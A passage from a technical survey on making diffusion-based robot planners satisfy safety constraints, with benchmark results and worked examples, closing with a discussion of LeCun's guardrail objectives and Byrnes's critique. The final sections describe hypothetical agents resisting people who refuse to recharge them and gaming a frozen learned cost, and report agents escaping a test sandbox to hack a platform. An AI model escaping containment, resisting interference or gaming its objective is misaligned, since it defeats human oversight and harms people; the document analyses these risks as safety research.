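DiRecT is derived from the problem of finding the smallest total push during denoising that makes every finished plan satisfy the constraints. Solving this problem would keep the planner as close as possible to its original behaviour, just as minimizing the KL divergence did for the sum of energies. An exact solution is impractical, so DiRecT looks only one denoising step ahead and relies on the estimate of the clean plan.

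With these approximations, DiRecT no longer guarantees the smallest departure from the base planner. It still guarantees that the finished plan is permitted, because the algorithm chooses only from permitted plans. This assumes that a permitted plan exists and that the solver finds one. The guarantee covers the constraints as the designer wrote them, which usually apply to the listed positions and not to the path between them.

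In practice, whether a plan satisfies every constraint depends heavily on the solver. For tests with up to 20 robots, Giaretta and colleagues wrote a fast solver that penalises leftover collisions instead of forbidding them and stops after a fixed number of rounds, so DiRecT's plans could still violate constraints. When 20 robots moved along conveyor lanes under the strictest speed limit, 72.4% of the plans satisfied every constraint.

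In a test with 12 robots circling a central obstacle, correcting the plan throughout denoising helped much more under a strict speed limit than under a loose one. Under the strictest limit, 99.7% of DiRecT's plans satisfied every constraint, compared with 7.5% when the same solver projected each finished plan once. Under the loosest limit, the figures were 100% and 99.7%. DiRecT took about 65 seconds under the strictest limit and the single projection took about 5, so projecting once at the end may be the better choice when the constraints are easy to satisfy.

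### A drift that grows during denoising

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeGuard*, add a push towards the permitted set that gets stronger as the noise disappears. Let $\ell(y)$ be zero for permitted plans and positive for all others. At denoising time $t$, which runs down to zero, the added drift is

$$b(y,t) = -\gamma(t)\,\nabla \ell(y)$$

where $\gamma(t)$ starts near zero and grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero. This is guidance with the constraint energy $\ell$ and a weight that rises to infinity, so the soft constraint becomes a hard one by the end.

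Qiu and colleagues prove that the finished plan is permitted with probability one, but only for an ideal process that runs in continuous time. The proof assumes that the gradient of $\ell$ is, on average, strong enough to bring forbidden plans back to the permitted set, and that this push eventually outweighs both the network's drift and the random noise. BridgeGuard takes a limited number of steps with a finite weight, and a network estimates $\ell$ from the car's sensors. They state that the guarantee doesn't carry over to this version.

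The gradient condition is hard to meet even with perfect sensors, because BridgeGuard's $\ell$ is very flat in the middle of an obstacle. Along the obstacle's axis, the gradient halfway between the centre and the edge is about 255 times weaker than at the edge. A path that clips another car's bumper therefore gets a much stronger push than one that goes straight through the car.

BridgeGuard fits a smooth curve to the waypoints and adjusts only the curve's few parameters, to avoid bending the path unnaturally. Without retraining either planner, it raised DiffusionDrive's success rate on the simulated driving benchmark Bench2Drive from 58.18% to 74.09%, and that of the stronger BridgeDrive from 74.99% to 76.36%. These gains suggest that the drift is useful, but they don't test the theorem, because the success rate counts completed drives rather than plans that satisfy the constraints.

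### Shielding

A shield accepts an action only if the robot could still reach safety afterwards. It relies on a backup policy, a simple rule such as braking to a halt, and on a set of states in which that policy can keep the robot safe forever. The shield simulates each planned action followed by the backup policy. If the simulated robot stays safe and reaches one of those states within a fixed time, the shield accepts the action. Otherwise, it replaces the rest of the plan with the backup policy.

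Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The planner chooses an action every tenth of a second. At 12 metres from the wall, the shield accepts another step at full speed, because the car will then be 11 metres away and can still stop. At 10.5 metres it rejects the same step, because the car would have only 9.5 metres left.

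Kim and colleagues prove by induction that a robot that starts in one of the safe states stays safe, because either the next action leaves a working backup or the robot uses the backup that the previous check confirmed. The proof covers every time step in the finished plan. It also covers the time after the plan ends, which a rule about the plan alone doesn't. It assumes an exact model of the robot, a backup policy that works from every state it may need to handle, and safe movement between time steps.

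Their planner generates candidates by diffusion but calculates the denoising direction from a known model and cost function instead of learning it. At each step it shields many candidates and averages them, giving better ones more weight. The average of safe plans can be unsafe, since a path left of a pillar and a path right of it average to a path through the pillar. They therefore also shield the final plan. Planning took less than a second, even for a tractor with a trailer, because a graphics processor can simulate all the backups in parallel.

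The same check could work on the actions of a learned planner, but it wouldn't account for the learned energy. Once the shield switches to braking, the robot makes no progress until it replans. Ku and Lyu also warn that emergency braking, a common fallback, can be dangerous in dense traffic. Speed changes that keep the car moving are often safer there, if the filter acts early enough.

### Checking every instant of a path

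Most of these methods check the path at a limited number of moments, so a fast robot can pass through a thin obstacle between two checks. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing the path as a chain of polynomials in time. Its planner, GlobMP, can then use algebra to check a whole piece of the path.

Suppose a robot moves in a straight line from (−2, 0.3) to (2, 0.3) as time $t$ runs from 0 to 1, past a round obstacle of radius 0.5 at the origin. Its squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius is

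$$g(t) = (4t-2)^2 + 0.3^2 - 0.5^2 = 16t^2 - 16t + 3.84$$

The path is permitted if $g(t)$ is never negative. Checks at times 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 all pass. But $g$ is zero at 0.4 and 0.6 and negative between them, so the robot is inside the obstacle for a fifth of the journey. For a curved path, $g$ has a higher degree, but a computer can still find its lowest point. The same method works for moving obstacles if their paths are also polynomials, and for pairs of robots that must stay a minimum distance apart.

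GlobMP alternates between smoothing the path and repairing violations. To repair a violation, it finds the times at which $g$ is most negative and adjusts the curve's parameters to raise $g$ there. If a learned planner supplies a proposal, GlobMP requires the path to stay within a chosen distance of it at every instant. The learned energy has no other effect on the result, so within that distance GlobMP optimizes for smoothness rather than similarity to the demonstrations.

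#### What the convergence theorem assumes

Amiri and colleagues prove that the cost of GlobMP's path approaches the lowest possible cost as the number of polynomial pieces grows. The cost here measures only smoothness. The theorem has several assumptions:

- Obstacles and proposals move continuously along piecewise polynomial paths.
- A permitted path exists, and its two endpoints have some clearance.
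- The endpoints fix enough values, such as position and velocity, to match the derivative in the cost. If the cost penalises the $k$th derivative, there must be at least $k$ fixed values per coordinate.
- The search starts from the best permitted curve on a fine grid of possible curves.
- An exact solver carries out each repair.

For any small tolerance, the method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost while violating no constraint by more than a small multiple of that tolerance. To satisfy the constraints exactly and still approach the minimum cost, the problem must also be stable, meaning that making the obstacles very slightly larger raises the minimum cost only slightly. A problem can be unstable if it has a gap exactly as wide as the robot, because enlarging the obstacles at all makes the gap too narrow and may force a long detour.

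The grid is the main practical obstacle, because 20 free numbers with only ten values each already give $10^{20}$ possible starting curves. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a fast general method, which is consistent with the earlier results on how hard it can be to find a permitted plan. In their experiments, Amiri and colleagues started from a few sensible guesses and used an approximate repair, and they say the theorem doesn't certify any of the resulting paths as optimal. The check at every instant is still useful because it applies to the final path no matter how the search found it.

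GlobMP planned collision-free paths for 200 simulated robots in two minutes on a CPU, or 28 seconds on a GPU. Amiri and colleagues also used it to correct two learned policies on a two-armed humanoid robot. A vision-language model chose the constraints based on the scene, and GlobMP enforced them. With nine or ten trials per condition, the success rate stayed the same or rose on each of four tasks. GlobMP enforced joint limits exactly but limits on hand position only approximately, because it replaced the arm's geometry with a linear formula.

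#### Why two tests of DiRecT disagree

Both teams tested DiRecT on a conveyor map with 12 robots and the same speed limits. In Giaretta and colleagues' tests, DiRecT found a permitted joint plan in every trial, using 128 candidates per trial. In Amiri and colleagues' tests, however, it found none with 64 candidates, while GlobMP succeeded in 90% to 95% of trials with a single plan.

The number of candidates can't explain this. The more likely cause is that Amiri and colleagues drew start and goal positions at random, so robots rarely had to travel along a conveyor lane, which is what the map is designed to test. A learned planner has to extrapolate from its training data on such routes, while GlobMP uses no training data. On a map with a corridor, though, DiRecT succeeded at least 90% of the time with nine or more robots under the middle speed limit, compared with 60% to 75% for GlobMP, although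 DiRecT had 64 attempts per trial. On a highway map with a strict speed limit, GlobMP often reached its five-minute time limit, and it never succeeded with 18 robots.

### Soft and exact methods in the same maze

The maze test by Giaretta and colleagues compares several of these methods on rules added only at test time. A ball has to reach the far corner of a maze and avoid obstacles that weren't there during training. Each method makes one plan, and a simple controller then tries to follow it. The test uses two layouts, called broad and narrow, with 100 trials each. The table lists plans that avoid the obstacles separately from runs in which the ball avoids them. A higher task score means more progress on the original task.

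| Method | Broad: safe plans | Broad: safe runs | Broad: task score | Narrow: safe plans | Narrow: safe runs | Narrow: task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 0% | 0% | 1.60 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 4% | 1.59 | 0% | 0% | 1.62 |
| Projected diffusion | 100% | 22% | 1.12 | 42% | 78% | 0.16 |
| SafeDiffuser-RoS | 100% | 4% | 1.19 | 0% | 0% | 0.74 |
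| SafeDiffuser-ReS | 100% | 52% | 0.91 | 76% | 37% | 1.16 |
| SafeDiffuser-TVS | 100% | 4% | 1.22 | 0% | 0% | 0.73 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 1.50 | 100% | 94% | 1.62 |

(The three SafeDiffuser rows are variants of the same method.)

Gradient guidance kept the task score high but almost never kept the ball out of the obstacles. In the broad layout, projected diffusion and all three versions of SafeDiffuser produced only safe plans, yet the ball entered an obstacle in 48% to 96% of runs. Giaretta and colleagues found that such plans often went through the maze's walls. The ball can't follow a plan through a wall, so it ends up off the planned path. The ball could follow DiRecT's plans much more easily.

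Projected diffusion's 78% safety rate in the narrow layout is less impressive given its task score of 0.16. The ball probably got stuck in most runs, and a stuck ball counts as safe if it isn't inside an obstacle.

All the exact methods were slow compared with Diffuser, which took 0.3 seconds per plan, and gradient guidance, which took 3.6. DiRecT took 18 seconds in the broad layout and 98 in the narrow one, projected diffusion took 46 and 113, and the SafeDiffuser variants took between 129 seconds and 24 minutes. Part of the slowness comes from using a general-purpose solver that had to satisfy an approximate model of the ball's motion as well as the obstacle constraints. Giaretta and colleagues added that model to the competing methods too, so SafeDiffuser might do better in its original form.

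Another test used a robot arm that had to move past six pillars and other obstacles. The arm replanned as it moved, so it could recover from small errors.

| Method | Safe runs | Task success | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | 6% | 96% | 0.2 s |
| Gradient guidance | 88% | 98% | 6.6 s |
| Projected diffusion | 77% | 97% | 1.4 s |
| SafeDiffuser-RoS | 37% | 82% | 18.9 s |
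| SafeDiffuser-ReS | 22% | 86% | 12.9 s |
| SafeDiffuser-TVS | 30% | 85% | 13.3 s |
| DiRecT | 100% | 100% | 0.7 s |

Here soft guidance was safer than projected diffusion and every version of SafeDiffuser. A hard requirement on noisy plans, even one backed by a theorem, can therefore be less safe than a soft penalty. DiRecT was the safest method and the fastest with a constraint. All 100 of its runs were safe, but that is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Its proof doesn't rule out failures, because it covers only the plan and the arm doesn't follow the plan perfectly.

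### Corrections that leave the data behind

Plans that go through walls illustrate a general objection to correcting a plan during denoising. Recorded trajectories occupy a tiny region of the space of all lists of positions, because real robots can't teleport or pass through walls. In *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, Yang, Lee and Han (2026) argue that a strong safety correction can push a plan out of this region, so that it avoids the obstacle but no longer describes a possible movement. They call this manifold rupture.

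Their theorem considers a noisy plan that is already slightly outside the region, where the network pulls it back with limited strength. If the part of the safety correction that points away from the data exceeds that limit by a large enough margin, the plan's expected squared distance from the data increases at the next step. The margin needed depends on the plan's current distance and on how curved the region is.

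This proves that rupture can happen, but not that it happens often. The network's pull also grows as the noise disappears, since the gradient in Tweedie's formula is divided by the noise variance. A correction that outweighs the pull early in denoising may therefore be too weak to do so near the end. DiRecT's results also show that corrections during denoising don't have to ruin a plan. The maze data still support the concern. Another method in that test, Primal-Dual, produced only safe plans in the broad layout, but their velocity changes were about 370 times as large as those in Diffuser's plans. But smoothness is not a sufficient check, because projected diffusion's plans were smoother than Diffuser's and still went through walls.

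#### Removing unsafe states before denoising

Yang and colleagues apply the rule before diffusion begins. They group the recorded states into a limited number of typical states, which become the nodes of a graph. They connect two nodes if a demonstration moved from one to the other within a fixed number of steps. Given a new rule, the planner deletes the nodes that break it and finds the shortest remaining path. A diffusion model then fills in the movement between neighbouring nodes.

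Each connection in the graph has a learned energy, which is a weighted sum of its length and $-\log P$, where $P$ is how often the demonstrations made that transition. Deleting a node is equivalent to giving it infinite constraint energy. Because the graph is small, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the exact minimum of the combined energy, which is rarely possible for full trajectories.

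The guarantee for the detailed path is only probabilistic. Let $M$ be the number of segments, $H$ the total duration, $\delta$ the smallest safety margin along the route and $\sigma$ the size of the random deviations. The probability that some segment strays further than $\delta$ from the route is at most

$$2M\exp\left(-\frac{2M\delta^2}{\sigma^2 H}\right)$$

If $\delta^2/(\sigma^2 H)$ is 0.5, the bound falls from 74% with one segment to 6.7% with five and 0.09% with ten. If the ratio is 0.1, the bound with ten segments is above 100%, so it is uninformative. The formula also assumes that the segments are independent once the nodes are fixed, and that the diffusion model's errors behave like a random walk with fixed endpoints.

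In a maze with one unsafe region near a narrow corner, the graph method reached the goal without a collision in 98% of 100 runs. Earlier methods, including SafeDiffuser, did so in 40% to 50%. SafeDiffuser's plans stayed just outside the region, while the graph method's plans took a different route that stayed much farther away. The 98% isn't comparable with DiRecT's 97%, because this test didn't include DiRecT and the other maze test used different start positions, goals and obstacles.

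The graph method also depends more on the demonstrations. It tests one typical state per node, so it can miss a small hazard between two nodes that pass the test. If no demonstration went around the hazard, deleting the unsafe nodes may leave no route. The planner then at least reports a failure instead of producing a movement that the robot can't make.

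## Why a safe plan may still lead to an unsafe outcome

Exact enforcement ensures that a plan satisfies a formula, but the robot still has to carry out the plan. In the broad maze that Giaretta and colleagues used, every plan from projected diffusion avoided the added obstacles. The ball following those plans still spent an average of 42 steps per run inside the obstacles, compared with 46 without any constraint. One version of SafeDiffuser, whose plans were also all safe, did worse, at 66 steps.

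DiRecT cut the average to 0.45 steps, or 45 steps over 100 runs. All 45 occurred in the three runs that failed, and the reported spread implies that one of those runs accounts for about 38. In the narrow layout, six failed runs total 23 steps. Most of these failures look like brief clips of an obstacle's edge, which a wider margin might have prevented, but the 38-step run does not look like one.

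### From the written rule to the movement

Suppose a warehouse robot has to keep clear of shelves and people, and the constraint energy measures distances from the robot's body. If the robot carries a ladder that sticks out by a metre, a plan that swings the ladder into a shelf still has zero constraint energy. A larger weight or a better sampler makes no difference, because the search has no violation to correct. Similarly, the maze plans that went through walls passed their safety check because the check covered only the added obstacles.

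Even a complete rule relies on a map of the room, which can be wrong. If the camera places a shelf 20 cm too far to the left, the planner keeps its distance from the wrong spot and may pass too close to the real shelf. An object that the camera misses adds no energy to steer the plan away from it. Moving objects also need a forecast. The safety filter of Ku and Lyu uses predicted paths for other cars, so it can be wrong about where a car will be in two seconds even if the sensors locate it perfectly now.

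Some hazards have no simple formula, so the designer has to train a detector for them. A detector that is right on nearly every plan can still be a poor constraint. Suppose only 0.1% of the base planner's plans are safe, and the detector passes all of these but also wrongly passes 0.1% of the dangerous ones. Among 10,000 plans, 10 are safe and about 10 dangerous ones also pass. About half of the plans that satisfy the constraint are dangerous, even though the detector is right 99.9% of the time. Following the detector's gradient can make this worse, because it moves the search towards any plan the detector passes, including those it passes by mistake.

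The predicted states can be wrong too. In the earlier shielding example, the car had just enough room to stop before the wall. If rain reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the car hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second. Ku and Lyu's car model has no term for sliding tyres, so their proof holds only for a car that always goes where its wheels point.

Finally, a controller has to turn the plan into motor commands. It may lag behind on a sharp turn or overshoot when a gust of wind pushes the robot. Frequent replanning corrects some of these errors before they build up, but a robot close to an obstacle may not have time to correct.

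### What a safety margin covers

If the designer can bound the errors, a margin can absorb them. Let $\hat d$ be the planned distance from the robot's centre to the shelf on the map, and $d$ the true distance when the robot gets there. If the robot is never more than $e_{\text{track}}$ from its planned position and the shelf is never more than $e_{\text{map}}$ from its mapped position, then

$$d \geq \hat d - e_{\text{track}} - e_{\text{map}}$$

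because in the worst case both errors bring the robot and the shelf closer together.

Suppose the robot has a radius of 30 cm, the tracking error is at most 12 cm and the map error is at most 5 cm. The robot avoids contact if $d$ is at least 30 cm, so the planner must require a planned distance of at least 30 + 12 + 5 = 47 cm. A plan that keeps 50 cm away leaves a gap of at least 3 cm, whichever way the errors point.

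Now a heavy load makes the robot swing 25 cm wide on a turn. The formula guarantees a true distance of only 50 − 25 − 5 = 20 cm, which is 10 cm less than the robot's radius. The robot can hit the shelf if it swings towards it, even though the plan is the same as before and still satisfies the rule.

A bigger margin could cover the 25 cm swing, but it would close off narrow passages. With 47 cm on each side, the robot needs 94 cm and can pass between shelves 1 metre apart. Covering the swing would require 60 cm on each side, or 1.2 metres in total, so no permitted plan would go through the gap. If the robot tracks better at low speed, the designer can instead make the margin depend on speed, so the robot can slow down to pass between the shelves.

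The margin also has to cover anything else the planner does not check, such as movement between waypoints and the small intrusions that a squared penalty allows. A margin of reasonable size cannot account for an object missing from the map.

### Safe now, trapped later

A plan can be accurate and safe through its last step and still lead to an unsafe outcome right after it. Suppose the two-step lava example also has lava in columns −3 and −1 of the row just beyond the pit. After LL, the agent stands safely in column −2, but both of its next moves end in lava.

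The agent can be trapped even before it reaches the doomed cell. Suppose it plans two steps ahead, carries out one action and plans again. At the start, LL has zero constraint energy, so the planner chooses it half the time. After the first L, the agent is in column −1, where a right turn leads into the pit and a left turn leads to the doomed cell, so it no longer has a permitted plan. Planning three steps ahead would have avoided this trap, but not a longer one.

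A planner is recursively feasible if having a permitted plan now guarantees it will have one at the next step. Kim and colleagues note that ordinary sampling-based planners offer no straightforward way to ensure that a robot can stay safe after a plan's last state.

One remedy is a terminal safe set, a group of states in which the agent can stay safe forever. Suppose columns 1 to 3 have no lava in any row. An agent in column 1 can go right, and one in column 2 or 3 can go left, so it never has to leave these columns. The designer adds a constraint energy that is infinite for any plan that ends outside them. This rules out LL and keeps RR.

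The guarantee follows by induction. After the agent carries out the first action of a permitted plan, the rest of that plan still leads into the safe set. Adding one more action that stays in the set gives a new permitted plan of the same length. If the planner keeps this plan as a candidate, it has a safe option even when the sampler finds nothing better. However, the planner also rejects plans that end in safe states outside the set, so the agent will be very cautious if its designer can prove safety for only a few states.

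The other usual remedy is a shield, which provides a verified fallback plan. Ku and Lyu describe two earlier systems, PACS and RAIL, that check a learned plan and switch to a backup policy when they predict a collision.

Kim and colleagues define a backup more strictly than their safety proof requires. Under their definition, it must reach the safe set from every state that is safe at that instant, including one where a car is a metre from a wall at full speed and no brakes could stop it in time. The proof requires only a backup that works from the states the shield has accepted. But the shield tests the backup on the planner's own map and model of the robot. In the rain example, the shield had verified the braking plan before the car hit the wall.

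### What calibration can promise

The 12 cm bound on tracking error has to come from somewhere. The designer could use the largest error seen in testing, but the next run might exceed it. Conformal prediction turns test results into a margin with a stated failure rate. The designer records the largest error in each of $n$ test runs, sorts these values from smallest to largest, and uses the value in position

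$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If the next run is comparable with the test runs, its error exceeds this value with probability at most $\alpha$.

"Comparable" here means that the $n+1$ runs are exchangeable, so every ordering of them is equally likely. With 99 test runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, the margin is the 95th smallest value. The new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and five of them are above the margin. The argument assumes nothing about the neural network or the shape of the error distribution, but it requires at least 19 test runs for a 5% failure rate and 999 for 0.1%.

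Recording the largest error in each run matters because a margin calibrated on single time steps would allow a 5% failure rate per step. If steps failed independently, 87% of 40-step runs would then contain at least one failure.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose 90% of runs are on dry floors, where 1% exceed the margin, and 10% are on wet floors, where 41% do. The overall rate is exactly 5%, which meets the guarantee even though runs on wet floors exceed the margin far more often. If every floor in the warehouse is then wet for a week, 41% of that week's runs exceed the margin, and the 5% guarantee no longer applies because the new runs aren't exchangeable with the old ones.

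Adding a constraint at test time can invalidate the guarantee even if the weather stays the same. Suppose the designer measured tracking errors while the robot followed gentle curves from the base planner. If a new constraint energy then forces the planner to produce sharp detours, the controller tracks them less accurately. The designer has to calibrate again with the new rule, its weight and the margin already in place, because all three affect which plans the robot follows. There is no time for 99 test runs if the rule has to take effect within seconds.

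### LeCun's guardrail objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wants to build AI systems in general around this kind of planning, an approach he calls objective-driven AI. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) describes a system with a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The system applies this model repeatedly to predict the results of a whole plan. A task cost measures how well the plan does the job, and guardrail costs apply to every predicted state. The system chooses actions by minimising these costs. When the outcome is uncertain, it can consider several possible futures and plan for the average or the worst of them.

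This is close to a combined energy. The main difference is that LeCun's first term measures task cost, not how closely a plan resembles demonstrations.

LeCun put the proposal most strongly in a February 2026 post, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. He argues that AI systems should be able to do nothing except pursue the goals people give them, and that they must also obey the guardrails "by construction". He rejects the idea that they would be safer without goals. LeCun (2024) calls his approach safety "by design, not by fine-tuning".

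There is a serious argument for putting a guardrail inside the planner, where it applies to every plan, however the user words the request. A hard mask on Gibbs sampling already works this way once the sampler has a permitted plan. A language model's restraint comes from training, so it depends on how that training carries over to requests nobody anticipated.

This holds only if the guardrails are hard constraints. In the slides they are costs, and a large enough gain on the task can outweigh any finite cost. The other half of the claim, that the system must fulfil its goal, is harder to defend. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun himself points out that search is intractable for most interesting problems. A system that finds no permitted plan can still satisfy its guardrails by doing nothing, if doing nothing is safe, but it won't have reached its goal.

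In his latest statement on this, in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that future objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (金融界, 2026). He accepted that building them isn't simple but called it a problem that engineering can solve.

#### What to write in the cost

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, disputes this. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) examines the 2022 paper in which LeCun set out the design. That paper gives the agent a hard-wired intrinsic cost, a single number measuring its "discomfort" in a current or predicted state. The module that computes this cost can't learn, which prevents its contents from drifting. LeCun suggests that it could include hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure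 at other people's joy.

Byrnes mainly objects that nobody knows what code to put in this module. An agent that minimises hunger, measured by its battery level, has a reason to stop people from refusing to recharge it. Byrnes expects that deleting hunger wouldn't solve the problem, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, would give an agent similar reasons to gain resources and resist interference.

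No obvious sensor measures kindness, so Byrnes guesses how a designer might measure it. People would rate video frames for signs such as joy, praise and pain, a network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designer would freeze the network inside the cost module. An agent could get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they praised it. It could also make videos with odd textures that happen to trigger high predicted ratings.

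A frozen network keeps its mistakes, and the planner searches for plans that score well, including those that score well only because of these mistakes. Byrnes sees the same weakness in the critic, a second network that learns to estimate a plan's future costs. The 99.9% accurate hazard detector has the same problem, but here the space of plans is much larger. A base planner's learned energy gives some protection, but LeCun's slides include no such term, and a system meant to find new solutions could use only a weak one.

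The strength of these objections depends on the guardrail. Byrnes is writing about systems that could do scientific research at a human level, and he says he is guessing at details LeCun left out. Crest Africa quotes a much simpler guardrail from LeCun, "don't run people over". A designer can write that as a minimum distance between a vehicle and each person it detects, which isn't possible for a guardrail against manipulating people. With the distance rule, the likely causes of failure are a missed pedestrian or a wet road, and engineers have ways to measure and reduce both risks.

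In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun explains that world models should make predictions in an abstract representation that leaves out unpredictable details. A guardrail that uses this representation can only penalise what the representation keeps. If the representation changes as the world model learns, a fixed guardrail may stop measuring what its designer intended. LeCun and Manyika also discuss systems that estimate how reliable their own predictions are, which would help a planner avoid plans whose outcomes it can't predict well. But LeCun brings up the idea to explain curiosity, where the system should try the uncertain action to see what happens.

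#### A reply to Byrnes, and LeCun's own answer

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by proposing additions to LeCun's design. One is an "altruism controller" that would record how much the prosocial and self-interested terms usually contribute to the cost in each kind of situation. If self-interest played an unusually large part in a plan, or the situation was completely new, the controller would make the system reconsider at a higher level. The reply also suggests extra critics to judge whether a plan meets human standards in fields such as ethics and science. It concedes that the controller could fail and that the result would not be provably safe, but points out that the same is true of other practical approaches.

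The controller is the more promising idea because it needs only a record of what is normal, not a definition of goodness. But someone still has to decide which terms count as prosocial, and a harmful plan can have an ordinary mix of terms. A commenter on the reply objects to the extra critics, and would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinion of good reasoning mattered.

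LeCun's general answer to fears about AI appeals to engineering. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. The comparison works fairly well for a robot with a measured clearance, whose makers can test its brakes and sensors in the conditions it will meet. It works less well for a learned guardrail, because a planner that minimises a learned cost tends to choose plans for which that cost is wrongly low, whereas a jet engine doesn't search for flying conditions in which its sensors give a false reading.

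In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, better containment would have prevented the attack. But by his account, the agents also pursued their objective faithfully when nobody had written down everything they must not do. An objective-driven planner with incomplete guardrails could fail in the same way.
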